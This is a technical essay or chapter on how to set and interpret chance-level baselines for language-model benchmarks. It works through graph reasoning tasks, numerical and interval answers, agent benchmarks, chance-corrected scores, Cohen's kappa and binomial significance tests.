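| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 38.75% | 28.84% | 23.03% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 42.61% | 33.92% | 26.60% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 47.46% | 35.53% | 28.31% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 90.03% | 81.17% | 72.53% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.35% | 91.27% | 87.88% |
| Published baseline, later version | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Naming only the two nodes (estimate) | 41% | 34% | 31% |

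A chance level of 50% makes sense for a yes/no question but not for a route, and random paths could not plausibly do equally well on 8-node and 25-node graphs. If 50% were right, the first four models in the table would be worse than chance at every level, and Claude 3.5's score of 57.04% on an extra set of graphs with 30 to 50 nodes would be only 7 points above chance.

The earlier figure of 0 is close to what a random sequence would score if all sequences were equally likely. But it is too low for a random valid path, because one of GraphOmni's seven graph types is a forest, a graph without cycles. Two nodes in a forest never have more than one path between them, so any valid path is the shortest. If the seven types are equally common, random valid paths would score about 14% overall from the forests alone.

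The fixed rule in the last row of the table, which always answers with just the two nodes in the question, shows how much a program could score without looking at the graph. Xu and colleagues' example graphs have no edge lengths, so whenever two nodes share an edge, that edge is the shortest path. The average numbers of nodes and edges they report imply that about 41% of node pairs share an edge in the easy graphs, 34% in the medium ones and 31% in the hard ones. If the two nodes in each question are drawn evenly from all pairs, the rule would be right about that often.

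By this estimate, Mistral and Llama-3.1 scored lower than the fixed rule at every difficulty level, and Phi-4 and the smaller Qwen-2.5 scored about the same as the rule on easy and medium graphs. These models may not have used the rule, but we can't tell from their scores alone whether they traced routes of more than one step. NLGraph guards against this problem by setting a minimum number of nodes for the shortest path. If the minimum is three or more, a direct edge is never the right answer.

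Xu and colleagues decided against partial credit because it is often unclear which of two wrong answers is better. They ask, for example, whether counting one triangle too many is better than counting one too few. This objection is weaker for routes, since valid paths are easy to rank by length. Partial credit would also have shown whether the weaker models gave long but valid routes or routes with made-up edges.

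### Separating invalid routes from long ones

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more informative benchmark, with 10,000 problems based on real networks, including flight routes, friendships and molecules. A model has to give the whole path or set of nodes, and a program then classifies the answer as correct, valid but not optimal, invalid, or missing.

On shortest-path problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed mainly by giving invalid paths. On graphs of 20 to 50 nodes, it gave the shortest path 72.0% of the time, a longer valid path 6.8% and an invalid path 19.2%. Of its valid paths, 91% were the shortest. On graphs of 4 to 19 nodes, that share was almost 99%.

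These figures are for graphs written as a list of edges. When Tang and colleagues wrote the larger graphs as a grid of ones and zeros instead, the share of invalid paths rose to 43.6% and the share of shortest paths fell to 44.8%. The task was the same, so the format must have made the edges harder to read. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were invalid paths, which a valid-path baseline never produces.

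### Random solutions to harder problems

Tang and colleagues also compared models with randomly generated valid solutions on four harder tasks. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every airport once and returns to the start. The graph edit distance task is to find the fewest changes that turn one molecule into another. The maximum independent set task is to find the largest group of people in which no two are friends. The minimum vertex cover task is to find the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge.

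The table shows how often each model's answer was better than the random one on the larger problems, which have 10 to 30 nodes depending on the task.

| Model | Travelling salesman | Graph edit distance | Independent set | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 82.4% | 25.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.6% | 29.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 21.6% |
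| Gemma-7b | 3.4% | 75.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% |

The travelling salesman comparison is the easiest to interpret. Tang and colleagues added a connection between every pair of airports, so any order of the airports is a valid tour and the random procedure needs no information about the network. A model that gave valid tours but ignored the distances would beat a random tour about half the time. Claude beat the random tour in 99.6% of comparisons, so it must have used the distances. The comparison is informative even though the models rarely find the shortest tour. GPT-4o beat the random tour on 95.2% of the larger problems, but in a separate comparison of graph formats it never found the shortest tour when the graph was a list of edges, so exact match alone would have scored it zero.

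On vertex cover, a random solution must still cover every edge, and the strongest models do badly against it. On the smaller problems, Claude lost to the random solution 82.2% of the time. It lost at exactly the same rate to two better algorithms, a greedy one and a more advanced one. If Claude had been giving valid but large covers, it should have lost more often to the better algorithms than to the random one. The identical rates suggest that it lost only when its answer was invalid, and so scored far below the baseline because it broke the rules of the task, not because it chose poorly among valid covers.

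The choice of baseline can also reverse the models' ranking. On the larger independent-set problems, GPT-4o-mini beat the random solution more often than GPT-4o or Claude did. But against the algorithm that takes the best option at each step, GPT-4o-mini managed only a tie in 1.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4o and 7.8% for Claude. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini more often gave small valid sets, while the larger models tried to find bigger sets and made more mistakes.

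Tang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "consistently outperforms random solutions across most scenarios". It won more than half of its comparisons in five of the eight combinations of task and size. The exceptions were the larger independent-set problems and both sizes of vertex cover.

### Legal moves and valid plans

The same issue arises in games. A random player that picks evenly among the legal moves never breaks the rules, because its program supplies the list of moves. At the start of a chess game, that list contains White's 20 legal first moves, whereas a language model that gets only a description of the board has to work out which moves are legal.

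Small error rates add up over a game. If 95% of a model's moves are legal and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. If an illegal move forfeits the game, the model could lose most long games to a random player even if its legal moves were excellent. Letting the model try again after an illegal move would make its results depend more on the quality of its moves, much as the restarting walk removes dead ends. Giving the model the list of legal moves, which the random player already has, would make the comparison measure only how well it chooses among them.

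In planning tasks, a plan can consist entirely of allowed actions and still fail to reach the goal, so the evaluator must also decide whether the baseline should draw only from plans that reach it. The worked graph is a small planning task if each action is a move along an edge and any route from A to D counts as a success. The one-try walk, which takes allowed actions at random, reaches D 75% of the time, while the random sequence succeeds 31.25% of the time. A baseline that draws from plans already known to work always succeeds, so it is useful only if the score also depends on how many steps or resources the plan uses.

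## Chance on numbers, sequences and other open answers

When the answer is a number or a sequence, the chance level depends on which answers the designer lets the random baseline guess.

### Maximum flow

One of NLGraph's tasks describes a network of one-way links, each with a capacity, and asks for the maximum flow from one node to another. The random baseline of Wang and colleagues picks a value between 0 and the sum of all the capacities. With partial credit, an answer t earns t/s if it is no larger than the true maximum s, and 0 otherwise.

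Call the sum of the capacities C. If every value from 0 to C is equally likely, the guess is no larger than s with probability s/C, and guesses in that range earn half credit on average. The chance level is therefore

s/C × 1/2 = s/(2C).

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the maximum flow is 3 and the capacities of all the links add up to more than 11 times that, so the chance level is about 4%. The flow can't exceed the total capacity of the links leaving the starting node, which have capacities of 1 and 2 in this network. A baseline could therefore draw from 0 to 3, and it would score 50% on average. Widening the range lowers the chance level without changing the task, and doubling C halves that level.

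The range also affects exact-match scores. A baseline that can pick any fraction will essentially never be exactly right. If it picks whole numbers from 0 to C, its chance level is 1/(C + 1), which is 25% for the narrow range and under 3% for the wide one.

On the harder networks, text-davinci-003 got its best partial-credit score, 22.07%, with chain-of-thought prompting. Wang and colleagues thought this was "more like guessing", because the score fell to 8.62% when they combined five samples. But if the model was guessing, it was guessing from a better range than the baseline, which would score below 5%. Chance is that low because these networks have 11 to 20 nodes, so the links leaving a typical starting node hold at most about an eleventh of the total capacity.

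### Diameters, triangles and search orders

GraphOmni has two tasks with numerical answers. The first asks for a graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, counted in edges along the shortest path. Xu and colleagues' random baseline picks a whole number from 1 to N, the number of nodes, and scores 11.20% on easy graphs, 6.70% on medium ones and 3.72% on hard ones.

This range is too wide. N is never the right answer, because a shortest path has at most N − 1 edges. Large diameters are also rare in many kinds of graph. When Xu and colleagues sampled 30-node graphs of two types, the average distance between nodes was 1.76 in one and 2.07 in the other, so most of the diameters were probably between 2 and 4. On graphs like these, always answering 3 would be right far more often than one time in thirty. Mistral's 6.97% on hard graphs is almost twice the published chance level,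 but it may be lower than the score from always giving the same answer.

The second task is to count triangles, sets of three nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. The baseline picks a whole number from 1 to an estimated upper bound, so it never guesses 0. However, three of GraphOmni's seven graph types can't contain triangles. These are forests and two bipartite types, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between them. If Xu and colleagues used all seven types equally often for this task, always answering 0 would score at least 43%.

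A third task asks for a breadth-first order, which lists the starting node, then all its neighbours, then their unlisted neighbours, and so on. Xu and colleagues put chance at about 0% because there are many possible sequences. But their scoring program accepts any valid order, and some graphs have many. If the starting node has an edge to every other node, every order that begins with it is valid.

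Such graphs are fairly common in GraphOmni. For one of the seven graph types, the generator draws an edge probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then includes each edge with that probability. The starting node has all N − 1 of its possible edges with probability p^(N−1), which averages 1/N over all values of p. A second type, for which the generator draws the number of edges uniformly, gives almost the same result. If the seven types are equally common, a random order that begins with the right node would score at least 2/7 × 1/N from these two types alone. The table compares this estimate with the results of three small models.

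| Baseline or model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random order (estimated minimum) | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 13.75% | 3.36% | 0.34% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 18.69% | 5.27% | 0.63% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 21.46% | 6.05% | 1.38% |

On hard graphs, Mistral and Llama-3.1 are slightly above the published baseline but below the estimate for random orders.

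### The best constant answer

A constant-answer baseline does not require choosing a range. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested large language models and small transformers on a set of tasks and used the accuracy of the best constant answer as the chance level.

One of their tasks uses a sequence of letters from a four-letter alphabet. The model starts at the last letter, finds the most recent earlier place where the same letter appears, and moves to the letter just after it. After three such moves, it reports the letter it is on. If at some point there is no earlier appearance, the answer is "none". Uniform guessing among the five possible answers scores 20%. But in sequences of eight letters, the search usually runs out of earlier appearances, so always answering "none", the best constant answer, scores 68%. A model scoring 60% is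 40 points above uniform guessing but 8 points below that constant answer. In sequences of 32 letters or more, the best constant answer scores only about 25%.

For tasks whose answer is a sequence, Altabaa and colleagues set chance at 0, which is usually close. They note one exception, a task on strings of balanced brackets. At the start of the string and after every bracket, the model has to predict which symbols could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The answer counts only if all these predictions are right. A string of 128 pairs requires 257 predictions, so random guessing would essentially never get them all right.

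A constant answer does much better. In some strings, the first bracket closes only at the very end. All such strings of the same length have the same right answer, because both an opening and a closing bracket are possible at every point in between. With n pairs, they make up

(n + 1)/(2(2n − 1))

of all balanced strings, which is about a quarter when n is large. The transformers that failed on strings of 128 or more pairs scored between 20% and 33%, close to this constant answer. Altabaa and colleagues required 90% for a pass, so setting chance at 0 didn't change their verdict. Without the constant-answer baseline, though, a score of 25% would look like partial success.

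### Rankings and tolerances in FactoryBench

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on sensor readings from industrial robots. In some questions, the model must put four items in order, such as the signals that would follow a collision, and it earns a quarter of the credit for each item in the right place. If the order is random, each item has a 1/4 chance of being in the right place, so one item is right on average and chance is 25%. That average is one item for a list of any length, so chance for n items is 1/n. With exact match, chance for four items would be 1/24, or 4.2%.

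Questions with numerical answers give full credit within a margin m of the true value and half credit within 2m. *FactoryBench* sets m to a twelfth of the signal's usual range R. The full-credit zone is 2m wide and the two half-credit zones add up to another 2m, so a guess drawn evenly from the range earns

(2m + ½ × 2m)/R = 3m/R = 25%

on average. This is slightly too high, because the zones around a true value near the end of the range extend beyond it. If the true values were also spread evenly, chance would be 23.3%.

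*FactoryBench* also tested a simple baseline without a language model. It guesses at random on multiple-choice and ranking questions and fits a straight line to the signal on numerical ones. After the benchmark's correction for chance, this baseline scored +4.3%, −0.2% and +6.2% on the first three levels of difficulty. The third-level score came mainly from one of the level's five question types, predicting a signal's course. The baseline scored +37.2% on that type (about 53% before the correction), which added 7.4 points to the level's average.

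*FactoryBench* concludes that the margin is too generous for this question type and that every model's third-level score is somewhat inflated. Robot signals change gradually, so a prediction that continues the recent trend often lands within the margin. This doesn't affect the 25% chance level for a random guess, because the straight-line method uses the signal. Its score shows that a model can earn credit for simple extrapolation, and it is the more useful comparison for this question type. On the other numerical question type at the same level, the straight-line method scored −17.8%, while the models scored between +19.7% and +63.4%, so extrapolation can't explain their results there.

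### Random intervals

In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would perform on 13 datasets. The algorithms try to infer from data which variables cause which. Three of the four performance measures run from 0 to 1, and the fourth counts errors. The models answered with ranges, and a range counted as correct if it contained the algorithm's average result over 100 runs.

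The models' ranges were correct 15.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.5% for a random baseline. Seven of the eight models scored below the baseline, and Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the models do worse than random guessing. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.4%, but with 208 predictions, its 2.9-point lead could easily be luck.

That conclusion depends on how wide the random ranges are. The baseline draws them "uniformly at random within the valid domain", which probably means that it draws both ends independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, such a range contains the true value x if one end falls below x and the other above it, which has probability

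2x(1 − x).

This probability is 50% if x is 0.5, 32% if x is 0.2 or 0.8, and 33% on average over all values of x, so the published 36.5% is plausible. If the baseline instead drew the lower end first and then an upper end above it, the probability would be at most 37% for any x, so an average of 36.5% would be very unlikely.

Ranges drawn this way cover a third of the scale on average, and the scoring doesn't penalise width. A program that always answered "0 to 1" would be correct every time on the first three measures. The random ranges and the models' ranges differ most in width on the error counts. If the largest possible count is one error per pair of variables, the random ranges for the study's four artificial datasets would have an average width of about 73 across the four measures. The models' ranges for these datasets had average widths between 3.8 and 23.8.

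A fairer comparison would count both width and misses. Statisticians often use the interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the true value. For a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, the penalty is 40 times the size of the miss, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 0.80. A range of 0.70 to 0.78 misses by 0.02 and scores 0.08 + 0.80 = 0.88. A range of 0.05 to 0.95 contains the value and scores 0.90. The narrow range scores slightly better, but Venkatesh and colleagues' scoring would count only the wide one as correct.

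Range width doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 gave wider ranges than Claude on the nine standard datasets, averaging 7.65 compared with 6.12, but it was correct only 15.4% of the time overall. One of the three prompts asked for ranges that capture 95% of typical outcomes, and such ranges should nearly always contain the average. A rate of 15.9% is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence even without a random baseline, but it doesn't show that random ranges would be more useful to someone choosing an algorithm.

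### Written answers that can be guessed

The chance of guessing a written answer depends more on how many different right answers there are than on how many texts are possible. *FactoryBench* does not correct its written scores for chance, because the possible texts are unlimited. In the 3,000-question version given to the models, half of the written questions ask for the cause of a fault and have 24 kinds of right answer, in nearly equal numbers. The other half ask which setting is wrong and have seven. A program that always named the same fault and the same setting, each with a plausible fix, would be right on about 4% of the first half and 14% of the second, or 9% overall. The six models scored between 5.6% and 21.5%, so at least one did worse than this program would.

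Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, mixes multiple-choice questions with written ones. After a small model scored 4.8% on it, the blogger ktibow, in *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, estimated what random guessing would score, using figures from Claude:

| Type of answer | Questions | Chance of guessing right | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
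| Multiple choice | 590 | 16.25% | 95.9 |
| Yes/no | 38 | 50% | 19.0 |
| Single letter | 19 | 3.85% | 0.7 |
| Simple number | 557 | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| Fraction | 30 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| Anything else | 1,264 | 0% | 0.0 |

Random guessing would get about 116 answers right, or 4.65%, and a simulation gave 4.63%. The small model got about four more right than that, which is well within the range of luck. Most of the right answers expected from guessing come from multiple choice, but about 20 come from written questions, nearly all of them with yes/no answers.

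This estimate is rough. The simulation uses the right answer to determine what type of answer to guess. A person could usually tell from the question that it needs a yes or a no, but not always that it needs a fraction. On the other hand, the simulation guesses numbers poorly because it picks evenly from −100 to 1,000, and small whole numbers are probably much more common answers than numbers like 683. If 5% of the numerical answers were the same number, always guessing that number would get about 28 questions right instead of fewer than one, and would raise the chance level by about 1.1 points.

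### Agents that do nothing

Evaluators often grade AI agents by checking the state of the software after the agent has used it. Some tasks require no change to that state, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. When a task does require a change, random actions would rarely produce the right state in a complicated system, so chance is probably close to zero.

τ-bench tests agents as customer service staff who have to follow a company's rules. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The benchmark checks that the booking database is in the right state and, in some tasks, that the agent's reply contains certain text. An agent that never responds leaves the database unchanged, so it passes this task without checking the ticket. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*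 (2025), an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. Repeated attempts don't change these figures, because the agent does the same thing every time.

An agent that does nothing is equivalent to a model that always gives the same answer, and it can outscore real agents. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page, an agent running on GPT-4.1 scored 16% and one running on DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. They presumably failed some tasks by making changes they should have refused to make. They may still have completed tasks that require a change, which an inactive agent always fails, so the comparison doesn't show that they were useless. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page also reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory rules, and recommends a version without them.

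*SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that have to watch for an event, such as a new message, and guards against a similar problem. An agent could pass, though slowly, by waiting until just before the end of the test and reporting the event whether or not it has happened. *SentinelBench* therefore includes 20 tasks in which the event never happens, and an agent passes these only if it is still watching or working when time runs out. An agent that always reports an event fails all 20, while one that keeps waiting and never reports passes them but fails the tasks in which the event happens.

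## Putting different chance levels on one scale

The same gap over chance can mean different things on different tests. A model that scores 70% on balanced true/false questions has a gap of 20 points, and so does a model that scores 30% on ten-option questions. But the first has covered 20 of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score, while the second has covered 20 of 90.

The chance-corrected score expresses the gap as a share of the available room. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, it is

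s = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Dividing a model's gap over chance by the largest possible gap sets chance to 0 and a perfect result to 1. A model with 70% accuracy on true/false questions scores 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and a model with 30% accuracy on ten-option questions scores 0.20/0.90 = 0.22. The second model would need 46% accuracy to match the first.

If every question has n options and the model answers all of them, this is Holzinger's correction divided by the number of questions. A right answer counts 1 and a wrong one −1/(n − 1). Chance performance always scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, but the lowest possible score depends on n. A model that gets everything wrong scores −1 on true/false questions, −0.33 on four-option questions and −0.11 on ten-option questions, so negative scores are hard to compare. The correction also magnifies random fluctuations in accuracy. On a true/false test,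 a 3-point fluctuation moves the corrected score by 0.06.

The formula works for any score with a known chance level. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used it in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* to measure how often a model agrees with itself. They asked each model to produce something, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked it whether its output was valid. They set chance at 1/2 for two-way checks and 1/K for choices among K options. A corrected agreement of 0.60 means 80% raw agreement on a two-way check but 70% on a four-option choice.

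### Correcting each question or the average

When the number of options varies, evaluators can correct each question and average the results, or correct the overall accuracy once, using the average chance level. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have four, so that chance is 37.5% overall. Two models with the same accuracy then get different scores under the first method:

| Model | Two-option accuracy | Four-option accuracy | Overall accuracy | Corrected once | Corrected per question |
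|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With per-question correction, a mistake on a two-option question lowers the score by 2 points, from 1 to −1, while a mistake on a four-option question lowers it by 1.33. Model B made most of its mistakes on the two-option questions, so its score drops more.

*MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for chance on each question separately. It has 4,016 questions about artistic intent in films, artworks, stage performances and games. The questions with a single right answer have four to eight options, so a wrong answer scores between 1.14 and 1.33 points less than a right one. This range is narrow enough that correcting the average instead would change the result little. The best model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, got a corrected score of 0.686. If the benchmark contains the intended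 mix of question types, the paper's other figures imply that Gemini got about 75% of the single-answer questions right and that chance was about 20%. Correcting the average would then give about 0.69.

The other questions require the model to select every right option, and Fan and colleagues report exact match on them without correcting for chance. Random answers score 6.04% on these questions, so Gemini's 51.90% would become 0.49 after correction. A score of 5% is therefore above chance in the first column, which is corrected, but below chance in the second.

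*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at. It has three question formats, two with a chance level of 1/3 and one with 1/2, so it corrects the score in each format for chance and then averages the three. A model that got 50% in every format would have corrected scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.17. *FactoryBench* corrects each item for the same reason, since a raw score of 0.5 matches chance if chance is 1/2 but exceeds it if chance is 1/4.

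### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two people agree when they label the same items. It has the same form:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Here a is the share of items on which the two agree, and c is the agreement expected if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own label rates. If one is a model and the other is the answer key, c is the expected accuracy of a blind strategy, q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, where the q's are the model's own answer rates. Kappa therefore compares each model with a random guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does.

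This matters most when one label is rare. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 20 items out of 100. One model always answers "no" and is right on 80 items. Another answers "yes" 20 times, 10 of them correctly, and is also right on 80 items. Both have a corrected score of 0.60 when measured against a coin flip. But kappa uses a chance level of 80% for the first model and 68% for the second, which gives them kappas of 0 and 0.38.

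In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) asked four language models to label comments that people had written while checking code for security flaws. The labels recorded, for example, whether a comment mentioned a line number. A useful label applies to only a minority of comments, so a model can be accurate just by using it rarely. The models' raw accuracy was over 75%, but their accuracy corrected for chance was only half as high. These figures imply a chance level of roughly 60%.

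### Known or guessed

The corrected score has a tempting interpretation as the share of questions a model knows. It follows from the assumption that the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The guesses succeed with probability c, so

a = k + (1 − k)c.

Subtracting c from both sides gives a − c = k(1 − c), and therefore k = (a − c)/(1 − c). A model that scores 70% on four-option questions would answer 60% correctly without guessing, guess on the other 40%, and get a quarter of those guesses right, so one in seven of its correct answers would be a lucky guess.

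The same assumption supports per-question correction. In the earlier table, model A would know 80% of the two-option answers and 47% of the four-option ones, which averages to the 63% in the last column. Correcting just the overall accuracy gives the right average only if the model knows the same share of both kinds.

Like Holzinger's formula, the interpretation of the rescaled score as the share of answers a model knows fails when the model has partial knowledge. Suppose a model rules out two wrong options out of four on every question and guesses between the other two. It scores 50%, and the formula gives (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3, although the model doesn't know any of the answers. The formula can also give too low a figure. If a model knows 40% of the answers and is confidently wrong about the rest, it scores 40%, but the formula gives 0.20.

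On four-option questions, a model that always rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 50%. A model that reliably answers a third of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest also scores 50%, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Elimination scoring, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes, might. Under this rule, a model marks options as wrong and earns the share of wrong options it has ruled out, or nothing if it rules out the right one. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends this kind of scoring to deter guessing and reward models for identifying gaps in their knowledge. The first model would earn 2/3 on every question. The second would earn 1 on a third of the questions and 0 on the others, or 1/3 on average, provided it rules nothing out where it would otherwise guess.

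However, elimination scoring has a chance level too. If a model rules out two of four options at random, it keeps the right one half the time and earns 2/3 when it does, so it averages 1/3. The model that knows a third of the answers could guess this way on the rest and raise its average to 0.56, which is much closer to 0.67.

### The guessing ceiling

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses the known-or-guessed assumption to calculate how well any signal could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. One such signal is agreement, which is how often the model repeats an answer when asked the same question several times (eight in this study). Researchers treat frequent repetition as a sign that the answer is right. Self-consistency, the method behind the "five samples combined" results in NLGraph, relies on the same idea when it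 picks the most common answer.

Althoubi measured the signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Lucky guesses make a score of 1 impossible on multiple-choice questions. Of the model's right answers, a share k/a comes from knowledge and a share (1 − k)c/a from luck. The best possible signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one. But a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so the signal would rank it above a wrong answer only half the time. The ceiling is therefore

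k/a + ½(1 − k)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options. That gives k = 0.181, so 53% of its right answers would be lucky guesses and the ceiling would be 0.735. The agreement signal reached 0.605, which is 21% of the way from a useless signal to a perfect one and 45% of the way from a useless signal to the ceiling. Across eight models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, the signal was always at least 0.094 below the ceiling.

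Althoubi notes that partial knowledge would lower the real ceiling further. For the model that rules out two options every time, the formula gives 0.83, but each answer is a random guess between the remaining two options, so no signal could do better than 0.5. Confident mistakes would raise the ceiling, which Althoubi doesn't discuss. If Gemma knew 38.6% of the answers and were consistently wrong about the rest, none of its right answers would be lucky, and a signal could in principle separate them perfectly from the wrong ones. The formula gives an upper limit only if the model does at least as well as chance on every question it can't answer.

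Althoubi's own results raise doubts about this condition. When two Qwen3 models gave wrong answers to the same GPQA-Diamond question, two of those answers matched 61% to 77% of the time, depending on the model's size and whether its reasoning mode was on. Guessing evenly among the three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time, so the models clearly weren't guessing evenly. They might still have been right on a quarter of the questions they didn't know, if the option they favoured on each question was unrelated to which one was correct. But if well-written wrong options attracted them, they would have been right less often, and the formulas for k and the ceiling would both give figures that are too low.

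Comparing scores by their distance from the ceiling can also mislead. On GPQA-Diamond, the agreement signal for Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.773 with reasoning on, where the ceiling was 0.927, and 0.772 with reasoning off, where the ceiling was 0.876. Althoubi treats the larger distance with reasoning on as evidence that agreement works less well in that mode, but almost all of the difference in distance comes from the ceilings.

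### Reading NLGraph's headline gap

The NLGraph paper's most prominent claim about chance is that models scored 37.33% to 57.82% above random. The table shows the gaps for text-davinci-003 with chain-of-thought prompting, with shortest paths scored by exact match.

| Task | Accuracy | Chance level | Gap (points) | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, easy | 94.32% | 50% | 44.32 | 0.89 |
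| Connectivity, medium | 82.17% | 50% | 32.17 | 0.64 |
| Connectivity, hard | 77.21% | 50% | 27.21 | 0.54 |
| Cycle, easy | 84.67% | 50% | 34.67 | 0.69 |
| Cycle, medium | 63.33% | 50% | 13.33 | 0.27 |
| Cycle, hard | 53.25% | 50% | 3.25 | 0.07 |
| Shortest path, easy | 63.89% | 6.07% | 57.82 | 0.62 |
| Shortest path, hard | 29.50% | 6.69% | 22.81 | 0.24 |

The upper figure is the gap on easy shortest-path questions. The paper's results section attributes the range to the two true/false tasks, but the largest gap on those is 44.32 points. The introduction attributes it to connectivity, cycles and shortest paths, which is nearly correct, since the gaps for these three tasks on the easy questions run from 34.67 to 57.82 points.

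The lower figure, 37.33, doesn't match any gap over chance in the results. On a true/false task it would require an accuracy of 87.33%, which the paper doesn't report. It may come from an earlier run on the 150 easy cycle questions, where 131 right answers would give 87.33%. The published score corresponds to 127. If so, the headline describes only easy questions. On hard cycle questions the model was barely above chance.

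Wang and colleagues also report that either version of chain-of-thought prompting scores 22.81 to 62.83 points above chance on shortest-path questions. The top of that range matches the five-sample version's result on easy questions, apart from rounding. The bottom should be 22.31, because the five-sample version scored 29.00% on hard questions, which is 22.31 points above chance.

Among the easy tasks, shortest path has the largest gap over chance but the lowest corrected score, because its low chance level leaves 94 points between chance and a perfect score instead of 50. Its corrected score of 0.62 is also hard to interpret as the share of answers the model knows, because a model that doesn't know the answer may give an invalid path, while the baseline always guesses a valid one.

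### When the chance level is wrong or too low

The corrected score depends on c, so a mistake in c makes the score wrong too. Two tables in the appendix of the NLGraph paper list the chance level on shortest paths as 50% for exact match, but 6.07% and 6.69% for partial credit. This can't be right, because every exact match also earns full partial credit, so chance can't be lower for partial credit than for exact match. One of the tables covers a version of the task that uses cities and roads instead of nodes and edges. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 28.00% on the hard questions in that version. With a chance level of 6.69%, the corrected score is 0.23. With 50%, it is −0.44, which makes the model look far worse than random.

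A correctly calculated chance level can still be too low a baseline. In Mantha's study of medical questions, a method with no extra training scored 33.97% by comparing a language model's internal representations of the question and the options. Its corrected score is 0.12 relative to uniform guessing, but 0.08 relative to always picking the option that was most often right in the training data.

The difference is larger in MuseBench. Claude 4.6 Opus had a corrected score of 0.551 with the video, a transcript of its audio, the question and the options. It scored 0.319 with only the question and options, and 0.187 with only the options. Claude could therefore get more than half of its corrected score without the video or transcript. If the starting point is 0.319 instead of uniform guessing, Claude covered only 34% of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

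On a single test with a fixed chance level, the correction only shifts and stretches the scores, so it adds no information about how a model reached its answers. In the PASCAL contest, the program that counted shared words scored 0.136 after correction, and the run that included formal logical inference scored 0.126.

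## How high luck alone can score

The chance level is an average, so a guesser will often score above it. On 100 true/false questions, coin-flipping gets 50 right on average, but exactly 50 only about 8% of the time. To judge whether a model's score could be luck, we need to know how often guessing does at least as well.

### Testing one score against chance

Suppose a guesser answers n questions independently, with probability c of being right on each. The number of right answers then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k right answers is

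P(k) = C(n, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k questions that the guesser could get right. With n = 100 and c = 0.5, adding up P(k) from 59 to 100 gives 0.044. A coin-flipper therefore gets 59 or more right about 4.4% of the time. For 58 or more the probability is 6.7%, so 59 is the lowest score that passes the usual 5% test.

The 4.4% covers only high scores. If evaluators would also have treated a score of 41 or less as a finding, they should include those low scores too, which doubles the probability to 8.9%.

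A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a score. Evaluators calculate a 95% interval by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of tests. The familiar method takes the observed accuracy a and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many questions follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that these intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

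(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

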